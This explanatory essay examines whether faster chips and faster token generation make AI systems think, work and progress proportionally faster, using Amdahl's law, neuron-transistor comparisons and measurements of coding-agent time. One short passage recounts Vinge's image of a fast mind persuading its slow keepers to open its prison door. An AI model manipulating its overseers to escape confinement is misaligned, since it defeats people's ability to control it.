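# Does faster hardware make an AI system's overall progress faster?

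## The question and the arithmetic of a partial speed-up

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems run on transistors that switch millions of times faster than the neurons in a brain can fire. Some writers on the future of AI infer that machines will think, work and learn millions of times faster than people. But thought may not speed up as much as the chips do, and finished work and new knowledge may not speed up as much as thought. Setting the chips aside, the simplest question is whether a machine that thinks s times faster also finishes its work, or gains knowledge, s times faster.

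People who answer yes usually start from the view that limited brain power holds progress back. In a short essay, *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) described human brain power as arguably the main limit on how fast civilisation develops. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, describes an argument built on the same premise, which he calls the "speed explosion" and traces to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky in 1996. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and that AI systems as capable as people take over the designing. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and the endless series adds up to four years. Chalmers notes that the laws of physics would cut the series short, and that Yudkowsky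 later stopped endorsing the argument from hardware trends. The writer Kevin Kelly raises a different objection, that faster thought would soon be held up by slower processes, according to *Superintelligence 6*, part of an online study guide to Bostrom's later book.

### Faster, more numerous or better

That later book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014), supplied the standard term "speed superintelligence" for a mind that can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster (as summarised in EA Forum's *Speed superintelligence*). Bostrom's simplest example is a whole brain emulation, a computer model that reproduces the workings of a particular brain, running on fast hardware. He writes that an emulation running at 10,000 times brain speed could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon (reprinted in Milan's *On the potential of superfast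 minds*, 2024).

Writers often confuse thinking faster with running more copies or thinking better. Thinking speed is the number of dependent reasoning steps, each needing the result of the one before, that a system completes per unit of calendar time. Running more copies doesn't change that number for each copy. Software is easy to copy, and as Bostrom points out in an excerpt in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, exact copies of a program can quickly fill whatever hardware is available. But copies help more with some tasks than others. *Superintelligence 5*, from the same study guide, gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten ordinary people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one.

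Thinking better means reaching results that slower or less numerous minds would not reach at all. In *Technological Singularity*, the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge (1993) used the term "weak superhumanity" for a human-like mind that merely runs fast, and doubted that speed alone would amount to much more. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed through a thousand years of a dog's life, would ever arrive at a human insight. Chalmers likewise treats speed and intelligence as independent, so an increase in speed alone does not count as an increase in intelligence.

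### Calendar time, order and delay

Calendar time is all the time that passes, including waiting. A passport application may take twenty minutes to fill in and three weeks of calendar time to go through. Filling in the form ten times faster saves eighteen minutes, but the passport still takes three weeks to arrive.

Serial steps must follow one another, while parallel steps can run at once. Six cooks can peel a sack of potatoes in about a sixth of the time one cook needs, but extra bakers don't make dough rise sooner. Most jobs include both kinds of step. *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (Sandberg, 2018) gives the example of adding a long list of numbers. One processor must add them one at a time. Many processors can add the numbers in pairs, then add the pair sums in pairs, and so on, which takes ten rounds for 1,024 numbers. The rounds cannot run at once because each needs the sums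 from the round before. Such a chain of dependent steps is the job's critical path, and its length sets the job's minimum time, however many processors are used.

Latency is the delay before one result arrives, and throughput is the number of results per unit of time over all requests. Doubling the number of buses on a route doubles the passengers carried per hour (throughput), but each passenger still spends forty minutes on board (latency). Extra copies of an AI system likewise raise throughput, but they shorten the latency of a single job only where the job splits into parallel parts. Higher thinking speed shortens every step that consists of thinking, including those that must happen one after another.

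### Amdahl's law

The rule for speeding up only part of a job comes from computer engineering. Amdahl (1967) argued against the hope that machines with many processors would soon outperform single-processor machines. He noted that about 40 per cent of the instructions run in working programs were "housekeeping", or the management of data, and that this work seemed to be serial. A special-purpose machine might halve it but was unlikely to cut it to a third. Housekeeping alone would then limit the speed-up to between five and seven times, however many processors shared the rest of the work.

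Amdahl's paper has no equations, but the formula that engineers now call Amdahl's law takes only a few lines to derive, and it applies to thinking as well as to processors. Suppose that a job takes a time T, and that a share f of this time is thinking. The thinking then takes fT and everything else takes (1−f)T. A machine that thinks s times faster needs only fT/s for the thinking, while everything else takes as long as before. The new total is (1−f)T + fT/s. Dividing the old total by the new one gives

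overall speed-up = 1 / ((1−f) + f/s)

As s grows, the term f/s shrinks towards zero, and the overall speed-up approaches 1/(1−f). It never exceeds that value.

A project might take 100 days, with 60 spent thinking and 40 spent waiting for things like test runs and deliveries. If faster hardware speeds up only the thinking, the fraction f that gets faster is 0.6, and the ceiling on the overall speed-up is 1/0.4, or 2.5 times.

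| Thinking speed | Days of thinking | Days of waiting | Total days | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 60 | 40 | 100 | 1 |
| 2× | 30 | 40 | 70 | 1.4 |
| 10× | 6 | 40 | 46 | 2.2 |
| 100× | 0.6 | 40 | 40.6 | 2.46 |
| 10,000× | 0.006 | 40 | 40.006 | 2.50 |

Most of the benefit comes early. The first tenfold increase in thinking speed saves 54 days, and the next saves little more than five. After the first increase, reducing the waiting time would shorten the project more than speeding up thinking again, since halving the 40 days of waiting would save 20.

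The formula also shows that a very large overall gain is possible only if very little of the original time is spent waiting. For a hundredfold overall speed-up, 1/(1−f) must be at least 100, so at least 99 per cent of the original time must be thinking, and exactly 99 per cent is enough only if the thinking becomes infinitely fast. With 99 per cent thinking and a machine that thinks 100 times faster, the overall gain is about 50. A millionfold gain on the 100-day project, the kind that comparing transistors with neurons suggests, would require everything except the thinking to take less than nine seconds.

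For real projects, f has to be estimated, and the published values are mostly guesses. Duraisamy, in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies the law to whole fields of science and engineering. He supposes that AI could address perhaps 90 per cent of what slows down pure mathematics and perhaps 30 per cent of what slows down commercial aviation, where companies must still build prototypes, satisfy regulators and replace fleets. The maximum speed-ups are then 10 and about 1.4. Duraisamy treats a tenfold acceleration of mathematics as plausible, but on his figures that would require an infinitely fast machine, and a machine a hundred times faster would achieve about ninefold. He says his shares are illustrations, and the contrast between the two fields is more reliable than either number.

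The AI company Anthropic has applied the law to its own staff. The company's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that its AI models now produce so much code that human review has become a new bottleneck, the step that limits the pace of the whole process. The models are quick, but they are also more capable and more numerous than their predecessors, so the case illustrates the law without measuring the effect of speed.

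If part of the design cycle keeps its old pace, the speed explosion becomes steady exponential growth. Suppose, for illustration, that manufacturing the new chips takes six months of the initial two-year cycle and never gets faster. Successive cycles then last 24, 15, 10.5 and 8.25 months, and they never drop below six. Manufacturing time would limit computing speed to doubling about twice a year, which is still very fast by historical standards, but the cycle lengths would no longer add up to a finite time.

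### The wait from inside a fast mind

A researcher who thinks at 10,000 times human speed experiences one calendar day as 10,000 days, or about 27 years. Waiting for the result of a one-day test therefore feels as long as most of a human career. In the 100-day project, the researcher finishes the 60 days of thinking in about nine minutes of calendar time, and the 40 days of waiting feel like almost 1,100 years.

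Bostrom describes this effect in the same passage as the afternoon thesis. To a mind at that speed, a falling teacup would seem to take hours to reach the carpet. The same effect limits which theses the mind could finish in an afternoon. Five hours would hold nearly six subjective years, which is ample for a thesis made up of reading, reasoning and writing, but a thesis that depends on a week-long experiment would still take at least a week. Sandberg makes the general point that if everything sped up equally, nothing would change, and that a speed-up shows only when some events move ahead of others. He adds that the slowest participant in any interaction sets the overall speed.

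### What the formula takes for granted

Amdahl's law is a piece of arithmetic, so disputes about it concern the conditions under which it describes a real project.

This arithmetic assumes that the steps stay the same and that those other than thinking take as long as before. *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) lists a fixed split between serial and parallel parts among the law's assumptions and argues that current computers no longer meet them. The split may also change in research. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) offers upper-bound estimates for very advanced future systems of about 100 times for cognitive tasks and about 25 times for physical ones. If both applied to the 100-day project, the thinking would take 0.6 days and the rest 1.6 days, an overall speed-up of about 45 times, compared with 2.5 if the other 40 days stayed fixed.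 These estimates extrapolate from favourable cases and assume better AI and robotics, not just faster chips. The other work could also take longer, for example if a faster thinker proposes so many ideas that the project needs more tests.

The law also assumes that the steps do not overlap. If the 40 days consist of four ten-day tests that the team can run at once, the floor falls to ten days. But if the team was already thinking while its tests ran, the project took less than 100 days. With complete overlap it took 60 days, and since the floor is still 40, faster thinking can speed it up by a factor of at most 1.5.

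Finally, the law assumes that more thinking cannot reduce the time spent waiting for tests. A machine that could work out a test's result in advance would not need to run it, and the 40 days would shrink in a way the formula doesn't account for. Much of the disagreement about fast AI is over whether this assumption holds.

### Larger jobs in the same time

In the best-known reply to Amdahl, *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, Gustafson (1988) accepted the arithmetic but questioned the assumption that the job stays the same size. He reported on three physics simulations run on a 1,024-processor computer at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre. Their serial share was between 0.4 and 0.8 per cent. For shares like these, Amdahl's formula gives speed-ups of roughly 110 to 200, but Gustafson's group obtained 1,016 to 1,021 by enlarging the problem as they added processors. Gustafson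 argued that people with a more powerful machine seldom run the old problem in less time, and instead run a larger one, with a finer grid or more time steps, in about the same time. The parallel work then grows with the machine, while serial work such as loading the program hardly grows.

For the 100-day project, this means keeping the 100 days and using all 60 thinking days at ten times the old speed. The team gets through what would have been 600 days of thinking at the old speed, on top of the 40 days of waiting. The enlarged project would have taken 640 days at the old speed, so the speed-up is 6.4 rather than 2.2. Amdahl's formula gives the same answer for the enlarged project, because thinking now makes up 600 of those 640 days. Amdahl was measuring how soon a given job ends, while Gustafson was measuring how much work a machine does in a given time.

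Both measures matter for AI. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which models people working with AI agents (models that repeatedly choose an action and read its result), draws a similar distinction. Extra agents let people handle more routine problems in the same time, but they do not remove the serial human thinking that a new kind of problem requires. Anthropic also reports that its employees use AI for work that nobody would otherwise have done, such as long-postponed repairs to its software. Measuring only how much sooner existing projects finish would leave out this work. Whether a larger job is more valuable depends on the work. A finer grid gives a physicist a more detailed simulation. In the 100-day project, if the only new data come from the 40 days of tests, the extra 540 days of thinking are all spent on the same measurements, and the answer still arrives on day 100.

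## From transistor speed to speed of thought

Amdahl's law takes the speed-up of the thinking, s, as given. A single step of reasoning takes many switching events, and many of them must happen one after another. A machine's thinking speed depends on the number of events in that sequence and the time each one takes. Comparing transistors with neurons suggests that s could run into the millions, but this comparison leaves out the length of the sequence.

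### Neurons and transistors

The best-known version of the comparison comes from Bostrom's 2014 book, in a passage that AI Impacts reprints. Biological neurons fire at most about 200 times a second. A microprocessor with a 2-gigahertz clock, the signal that paces its work, goes through two billion cycles a second, ten million times as many. Signals in the brain move along axons, the fibres that connect neurons, at 120 metres per second or less, while processors can exchange optical signals at the speed of light, 2.5 million times faster.

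Signal speed limits the size of a mind as well as its pace. If any two parts of a brain must be able to exchange a message and a reply within 10 milliseconds, each signal has five milliseconds to cross. At 120 metres per second it covers 60 centimetres, so the brain can be no wider than that. Bostrom calculates that an electronic system under the same limit could be about as large as a dwarf planet. But a machine meant to run a million times faster than a brain would need the exchange to take 10 nanoseconds. Light travels only 1.5 metres in half that time, so the machine could be no wider than that.

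A neuron and a transistor do different amounts of work each time they act, so neither ratio measures the speed of thought. A neuron combines signals from around a thousand others before it fires, while a transistor turns a current on or off, and multiplying two numbers takes thousands of transistors.

### The hundred-step rule

Brains can work with slow neurons because they use so many at once. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, explains this with the "hundred-step rule", from a 1982 paper by Feldman and Ballard. If a neuron fires about 100 times a second, anything a person does in a second, such as recognising a face, can take at most about 100 sequential steps. Bostrom thinks the true number may be only a few dozen. The total number of steps can still run into the billions, because the visual cortex has billions of neurons working in parallel.

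Computers have a great deal of what Yudkowsky calls "serial causal depth", the ability of events to happen one after another. He estimates that a 2013 processor could run about 10¹⁴ events in sequence in a day. A conversation that ran nonstop for the past 150,000 years, with a new remark every five seconds, would contain only about 10¹² remarks. He grants that each processor event, such as one multiplication, is much simpler than a remark.

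He adds that a 2008 processor would have done almost as well, because growth in serial speed had nearly stopped. The H100, an AI chip that Nvidia released in 2022, has a clock speed of about 1.8 gigahertz, a little below the figure in Bostrom's comparison. AI chips have become more powerful mostly by doing more arithmetic at once, which speeds up thinking only if the arithmetic in a chain of reasoning can run in parallel.

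### How long one token takes

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on all the earlier ones. To produce a token, the model passes the text through a stack of layers, each of which needs the previous layer's output. Erdil (2024), in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, worked out how long these steps took on the graphics processing units (GPUs) that ran most AI models at the time.

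He started from the clock. A GPU's clock ticks about once per nanosecond, but no useful computation finishes in one tick. On Nvidia's A100, fetching data from the nearest cache, a small memory on the chip, took about 30 cycles, and fetching it from the next one took 200 to 350. A matrix multiplication, the operation that accounts for most of a language model's work, took at least 4.5 microseconds however small it was, which is more than 6,000 cycles. One large enough to keep the chip's arithmetic units busy took about 100 microseconds, or some 140,000 cycles. A typical language model had about 100 layers, with at least two multiplications in sequence in each, so that

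200 multiplications × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds per token, or 50 tokens per second

In those 20 milliseconds, the chip's clock ticks about 28 million times, while a neuron at Bostrom's peak rate fires four times. Producing a single token uses up nearly all of the ten-millionfold speed advantage.

The limit applies to each sequence of text separately. A GPU can work on many users' requests during the same 20 milliseconds, so it may produce thousands of tokens per second in total while each user receives 50. Erdil concluded that total arithmetic was a better basis for comparison than clock speed. By his figures, the brain performs the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly as many as an H100, but uses 20 watts compared with the chip's 700. A leading model needed between 10¹¹ and 10¹² operations to produce one token, so hardware with the brain's capacity could in principle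 produce 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second. He wrote that the models of the day did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense.

His case against the clock comparison is convincing, but his substitute, total arithmetic, measures throughput and does not determine how soon one chain of reasoning ends.

Erdil's figure of 100 microseconds per multiplication assumes that the operator wants to make good use of an expensive chip. At the minimum of 4.5 microseconds, most of the chip would sit idle, but 200 multiplications would take only 0.9 milliseconds, or about 1,100 tokens per second. A large model could not have run that fast on an A100, because the chip must also read the model's weights, the billions of numbers learned in training, from memory. By Erdil's figures, then, a model could run faster on a machine with faster memory if the owner were willing to pay for speed.

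### What has changed since 2024

Two years later, such machines were in use. Yu and Nathan (2026) report in *Speeding up agentic workflows with WebSockets in the Responses API* that OpenAI's flagship models GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 ran at about 65 tokens per second. GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a coding model running on specialised hardware from the chip company Cerebras, reached 1,000, with bursts of up to 4,000. At that speed, delays in OpenAI's own software around the model became a noticeable part of the wait. A rate of 1,000 tokens per second allows one millisecond per token. If Spark also needs 200 successive multiplications per token, each takes about five microseconds, a twentieth of Erdil's figure.

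Part of this gain came from using a smaller model. *OpenAI sidesteps Nvidia with unusually fast coding model on plate-sized chips* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was larger and more capable than Spark, ran at 68.2 tokens per second, or about 2.5 times that in a premium-priced fast mode. OpenAI's Ultrafast mode, described in *Previewing Ultrafast mode* in August 2026, is a better test of the hardware. It runs GPT-5.6 Sol, then the company's most capable model, on Cerebras machines at up to 750 tokens per second. OpenAI describes this as up to 14 times the Standard speed, which implies a Standard speed of roughly 54 tokens per second. Only a small group of customers had access at launch. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* describes a smaller speedup of up to 2.5 times for the same model.

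Much of the difference comes from where the weights are stored. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026) gives Cerebras's explanation. A GPU keeps most of a large model's weights in memory outside the processor chip and must fetch them again for each token, so the memory's transfer rate determines how fast the model can run. If a model has 100 gigabytes of weights and the memory delivers three terabytes per second, for example, fetching the weights takes 33 milliseconds, which limits the model to 30 tokens per second however fast the arithmetic is. An operator can divide the weights among several GPUs that read their shares at the same time, but the GPUs must then keep exchanging results, which adds delay. Cerebras makes a single chip out of a whole silicon wafer and puts 44 gigabytes of fast memory on it, next to the arithmetic units. A larger model occupies several wafers, and each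 token passes from one to the next. Cerebras sells these machines, so it has an interest in promoting them, but OpenAI also gives the figure of 750 tokens per second.

Model size matters for the same reason. A smaller model has fewer weights to fetch and usually fewer layers to pass through. Erdil pointed out that removing layers makes a model faster but its output worse, so speed comparisons mean little unless the models produce output of similar quality. Many recent large models avoid part of this trade-off by using only a fraction of their weights for any one token.

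A large model can also produce several tokens in one pass. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all at once, which it can do because the whole draft is already available. The large model keeps the drafted tokens up to the first one it rejects, which it replaces with its own. If a pass takes 20 milliseconds and yields three tokens on average instead of one, the speed rises from 50 to 150 tokens per second without faster hardware. The gain is largest for predictable text, such as routine code, because the small model guesses it correctly more often.

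Hardware makers now design separately for the parallel and the serial parts of the work. A model can read all the words of a prompt at once but must write its answer in order. Investing News Network's *Cerebras and NVIDIA Collaborate to Accelerate Agentic Inference* describes a system in which Nvidia GPUs read the prompt and Cerebras wafers generate the answer. Lagonsin (2026), in *Gimlet & Cerebras to deliver AI inference at speed*, reports on a similar combination with a goal of up to 3,000 tokens per second but gives no measured speed.

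The most capable models run much more slowly in ordinary service. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, listed GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's September 2026 flagship, at 54 tokens per second in its highest reasoning setting, and later listed it at 71. Both figures are close to the 50 that Erdil calculated for the machines of early 2024. Hardware has raised the maximum speed about twentyfold, but the usual speed of a flagship has changed little. Developers have used much of the added computing power to run more capable models and serve more users at once. Since OpenAI has not disclosed Astra's size, outsiders cannot tell how fast a 2024 machine would have run it.

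### What is physically possible

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives a much larger number, which its online supplement defends in *How smart could a superintelligence get?* Transistors can switch billions of times per second, while even the fastest neurons, by the supplement's figures, fire about a hundred times per second. On these figures, a machine would think 10,000 times faster than a person even if it needed a thousand sequential transistor operations to do the work of one neural spike.

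In this argument, only sequential operations affect the delay. Representing the state of one neuron may take hundreds of transistors, but they can switch at the same time, so they make the machine larger without slowing it down. The supplement treats a thousand sequential operations as a generous allowance, enough for a spike whose strength changes a thousand times along its route, with each change affecting the next.

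The allowance leaves out the computation that determines whether a neuron fires. Scientists have no agreed figure for this, according to the supplement, which says only that well over a thousand further sequential steps would be surprising. The supplement also describes a simple version of such a machine, with the rules for each neuron wired permanently into the circuits, but this version could not learn. The 10,000-fold figure is thus a claim about what physics permits, whereas Erdil was calculating how fast existing GPUs ran existing models. The two can both be right, since a far faster machine may be possible even if a current one produces 50 tokens per second. But that possibility doesn't help a buyer of GPUs predict what speed to expect.

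In the discussion beneath Erdil's post, an engineer who works on AI chips proposed giving each of a model's 175 billion weights its own multiplying circuit, so that a layer could do all its multiplications at once. By the engineer's estimate, an H100 has about 564,000 such circuits, so the machine would need about 310,000 times as much silicon. It might run around a million times faster than a brain. Erdil objected that a machine with 10¹⁵ multiplying circuits would cover about two square kilometres, so a single clock signal could cross it at most about 300,000 times a second. The engineer replied that designers would divide the work among thousands of chips with optical links between them, though signals would still take time to travel from chip to chip. Even a clock of 300,000 ticks per second is 300 times the rate the engineer assumed for the brain. The engineer did not expect anyone to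 build the machine, because slower systems that share their hardware among many tasks earn more from the same silicon and power.

Yudkowsky acknowledged in 2013 that an early advanced AI might think more slowly than people overall if its developers needed a large part of the available computing power just to run it. He found this hard to assess because he expected better algorithms to matter more than hardware.

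### Tokens, words and thoughts

Tokens per second are easier to picture as words per second. In a comment on his own post, Erdil equated 50 tokens per second with about 20 words per second, and compared this with a person typing quickly, at one word per second. People speak English at roughly 150 words a minute and read it silently at roughly 240. These round numbers and Erdil's conversion give the following comparison.

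| System | Tokens per second | Words per second | Multiple of speaking speed | Multiple of reading speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil's estimate for early 2024 | 50 | 20 | 8 | 5 |
| GPT-6 Astra, higher reading | 71 | 28 | 11 | 7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Ultrafast mode, maximum | 750 | 300 | 120 | 75 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | 1,000 | 400 | 160 | 100 |

Erdil's conversion from tokens to words is conservative. A common rule of thumb for English prose, three-quarters of a word per token, would nearly double every multiple in the table. The fastest system would still produce text only about 200 times as fast as a person reads, far less than ten million times.

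These multiples describe how fast text is produced, which is not the same as how fast a model thinks. A chess player may see at a glance that a move loses, while a model may write several paragraphs to reach the same conclusion. A model may also recall in one token an obscure date that a person would take minutes to look up. Users never see much of what a model writes. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*, Astra at its highest setting takes 214 seconds on average to produce the first token of its answer. If it spends that time reasoning at 54 to 71 tokens per second, it writes between 11,000 and 16,000 tokens before its answer begins.

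Models also differ in how many tokens they need for the same task. Astra used 54.3 million tokens to complete Artificial Analysis's set of tests, and the median for comparable models was 72.6 million. A model that needs the median number would have to generate tokens a third faster than Astra to finish in the same amount of time.

Er reports two comparisons that show how token speed carries over to whole tasks. In the first, GPT-5.6 Sol in Ultrafast mode produced output 11 times faster than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. It finished Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, about seven times sooner (in 11 hours and 11 minutes, against 78 hours and 27 minutes) with comparable accuracy. In the second, a test of professional office tasks, Ultrafast mode made Sol 5.6 times faster from start to finish, although it speeds up token output by as much as 14 times. Cerebras ran both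 tests. The second is more informative because only the model's speed changed, while the first compared different models in different software.

### Longer reasoning in the same time

A faster model can give the same answer sooner, or it can reason for longer and give a better answer in the same time. Current reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and users can often set how long they reason. At 14 times the speed, a model could write 14 times as many steps in the same time. How much this helps depends on how accuracy rises with the length of the reasoning.

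GPT-6 Astra's score rises only slightly between its two highest reasoning settings. On Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines several difficult tests, the model scores 55 at the second-highest setting and 57 at the highest, while the average time per task roughly doubles, from 9.4 minutes to 19.2. If every further doubling of the time also added two points, a 14-fold increase, which is a little under four doublings, would add less than eight. But two settings are too few to show how the score rises with time, and the times cover whole tasks rather than reasoning alone.

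More reasoning helps more where a quick attempt leaves many avoidable mistakes. Online Tech Tips' *OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol shows dramatic improvements in legacy code migration including COBOL* (2026) reports on an internal OpenAI test in which GPT-6.1 Sol, a mid-range model, translated old business programs into modern programming languages. Accuracy rose from 86.6 per cent at low reasoning effort to 97.9 per cent at higher effort, cutting the error rate from 13.4 per cent to 2.1 per cent. Further reasoning could therefore add at most 2.1 points on this test. Nobody outside OpenAI has been able to check these figures.

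Some theorists expect diminishing returns nearly everywhere. Yudkowsky describes, but does not endorse, the case for an "intelligence fizzle", which holds that most interesting computing problems demand exponentially more work for each equal step in performance. If so, results grow with the logarithm of the thinking done, and a machine that thinks a thousand times faster gains only three times as much as one that thinks ten times faster. He also presents the opposing case from human evolution, in which substantial gains in mental ability did not take exponentially longer to appear. But those gains came from better brains, and the logarithmic argument is hardest to rebut when only speed changes.

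Extra thinking time can help a great deal in some domains, such as chess. A commenter on Erdil's post noted that around 1997, chess programs on ordinary computers could match the best human players only if they had far more time to think than their opponents. IBM's Deep Blue reached the level of the world champion, Garry Kasparov, at normal playing speed by running on a supercomputer. A chess program can use extra time to play better because the rules determine exactly what follows from each move, so it can always search further ahead. A model reasoning about a question in history or medicine has no such rules, and if it lacks a relevant fact or starts from a wrong one, more time may only lead it to elaborate the error.

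### A dog's mind at high speed

Vinge's sped-up dog, which he doubted would ever reach a human insight, is the extreme case of speed without quality. At a million times normal speed, its thousand years would pass in under nine hours. Vinge still thought speed mattered. In the same essay, he imagined a person locked up by keepers who think a million times more slowly, and had little doubt that the prisoner would talk them into opening the door. The prisoner has human abilities to apply at that speed, which the dog lacks. Vinge added that the result for the dog might be different if someone cleverly rewired its mind before speeding it up.

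One objection comes from the theory of computation. In *Genius dogs*, a message about whether a sped-up human or dog brain would count as a superintelligence, Bostrom (1997) pointed out that any person of normal intelligence with enough scrap paper can act as a universal Turing machine, carrying out by hand any computation that a computer can. With unlimited speed and paper, such a person could work through the steps of a program that reproduces a genius's thinking.

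Yudkowsky replies to this line of thought with the example of a person who cannot understand linear algebra. With endless time and patience, and a program supplied by somebody else, this person could simulate the mathematician John von Neumann on paper. The person would still not understand linear algebra, because the understanding would be in the simulation. Speed lets a mind carry out a known procedure sooner, but it does not provide the concepts needed to devise one.

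It is less clear whether human minds have a limit like the dog's. In Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder*, a mind at the human level can think about anything thinkable. If so, more speed would eventually be enough. Yudkowsky thinks the support for this idea is weak, though he concedes that all the future technologies people can now imagine seem to be within reach of human abstract thought. He thinks it unlikely that a species as young as ours has already crossed every important threshold.

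Improving the quality of current models can save time that would otherwise have to come from running them faster. OpenAI estimates from its own simulations that on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating computer software, GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6 per cent at about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scores 65.7 per cent at about 75 minutes. Running Sol nearly twice as fast would also cut its time to about 40 minutes, but it would not raise its score.

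## Computer tasks: where an agent's time goes

A faster model shortens only part of an agent's work on a computer, because the agent also has to wait for other programs. To fix a bug, for example, it has to find and read the relevant files, change some lines and run tests to check the change. The model does these things by writing tool calls, which are requests for a program to do something. A controlling program, called the harness, carries out each request and returns the result, which the model reads before writing its next call. *TomasuLLM* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined 212 recorded runs of very long programming tasks and found that this loop repeated an average of 242 times per run.

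### One turn of a coding agent

Suppose the agent has just edited a file and now needs to run the tests. Faster token generation is certain to shorten only one stage of this turn.

| Stage | What happens | Does faster generation shorten it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sending | The harness sends a request over the network, and the provider's servers check it and convert it into tokens | No |
| Reading | The model processes the text that is new since the last turn | Not necessarily |
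| Writing | The model reasons and writes a call to run the tests | Yes |
| Tool call | A computer runs the tests | No |
| Returning | The harness collects the output and adds it to the conversation | No |

Reading takes little time if the provider keeps the results of earlier processing in memory. *Agentic AI Workload Characterization* (Yuan, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) found that agents could reuse 84.6 to 99.5 per cent of their input this way, and that writing took more than 90 per cent of the model's time. Providers can speed up writing without speeding up reading. Anthropic's *Fast mode* delivers up to 2.5 times as many output tokens per second from the same Claude model, but the company says the benefit is not mainly a shorter wait for the first token.

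The next turn cannot begin until every result from the current one has come back. If the model makes several calls at once, it waits for the slowest. Leaving aside the overhead of sending and returning, Yu and colleagues therefore approximate the length of a job as

total time = sum over all turns of (model time + time of the slowest tool call)

Faster inference reduces the time the model takes in each turn. The duration of tool calls depends on other machines, such as the computer running the tests or the website the agent is searching.

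### When the service became the limit

The sending stage became the bottleneck when OpenAI launched its fast coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark. OpenAI's earlier flagships wrote 65 tokens per second, slowly enough to hide the time that its servers added to each turn, but Spark writes 1,000. For example, a 300-token tool call takes 4.6 seconds to write at the old speed and 0.3 seconds at the new one. If the servers add half a second per turn, their share of the wait, excluding the time the tool takes to run, rises from about 10 per cent to more than 60.

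According to Yu and Nathan, OpenAI's engineers responded from about November 2025 by keeping more data in memory, cutting out intermediate steps between servers and speeding up the automatic safety checks. These changes improved the time to the first token by close to 45 per cent, which was still not enough for Spark. The remaining problem was that the servers treated every request as new. Each time the agent reported a tool result, they reprocessed the whole conversation, even though most of it had not changed, so the work grew as the conversation got longer.

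OpenAI solved this with a connection that stays open for the whole job, using a standard protocol called WebSocket. The servers keep the previous state of the conversation in memory, so the agent sends only what is new. Some safety checks then cover only the new text, and tasks such as billing can run during the next request. An early prototype treated the entire job as a single long response that paused for each tool call. OpenAI gave up that design because outside developers would have had to learn a less familiar interface.

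Early users reported improvements of up to 40 per cent in their agents' work. According to OpenAI's *WebSocket Mode*, this figure applies to jobs with 20 or more tool calls. At 40 per cent, a ten-minute job would take six minutes if the figure means time saved, or about seven if it means speed gained. Short jobs gain less because they repeat the overhead fewer times.

The 40 per cent measures the effect of the new connection, not of faster token generation. Isolating the effect of token speed would require running the same model on the same tasks at two speeds, but Spark and GPT-5.2 are different models.

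### One model at two speeds

In the Cerebras test of GPT-5.6 Sol on office tasks, the model finished 5.6 times sooner with tokens generated up to 14 times faster. If it generated tokens 14 times faster throughout, Amdahl's law implies that generation had taken up about 88 per cent of the original time. The other 12 per cent would limit the total speedup to a factor of about nine, however fast generation became. If the tokens came less than 14 times faster, generation's share was larger and the limit is higher.

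Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Not All AI Agents Are Equal*, controlled the model more tightly by recording the outputs of Google's Gemini 3 Flash on three kinds of task and replaying them, so the agent took exactly the same steps each time. They ran the tools for real during each replay, but made the model's responses take one, two or three times as long as in the recording. They also varied the number of processor cores available to the tools, and started a new job every two seconds so that jobs competed for those cores.

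In their results, the model ran three times faster at the fastest setting than at the slowest. With eight cores, this made software repair 2.59 times faster. Web search sped up about 1.7 times, since the agent spent much of its time waiting for outside websites. Answering questions from a large store of documents sped up only 1.48 times, because searching the store took a lot of local processing.

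With two cores, the same threefold speed-up made software repair only 1.5 times faster and document search 1 per cent faster. A faster model sends its tool calls sooner, so more of them compete for the processor at the same time. In software repair, the share of scheduling periods in which the tools hit their processor limit rose from 41 to 78 per cent. The rest of the job therefore took longer, whereas Amdahl's law assumes that its time stays the same. The experiment covers only a threefold range of model speeds, and the fastest is the model's ordinary speed, so it can't show directly what happens at 1,000 tokens per second.

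Whether the extra speed is worth paying for also depends on whether someone is waiting for the result. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed* reports that fast mode cost up to six times the standard rate when it launched for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic recommended fast mode for live debugging and other urgent work, and standard mode for longer unsupervised runs.

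### Why measurements of agent time disagree

In measurements from 2026, tools took anywhere from 2 to 90 per cent of an agent's time. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) timed Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, on 144 runs of software repair. The model took 40 to 45 per cent of the time and tools took 13 to 24 per cent. *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested one model in three harnesses. Tools took between 13 and 48 per cent of the time, and the harness itself took up to 9 per cent. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) covered a wider range of work. In five of its ten applications, tools and other components outside the language model took at least as much time as the model.

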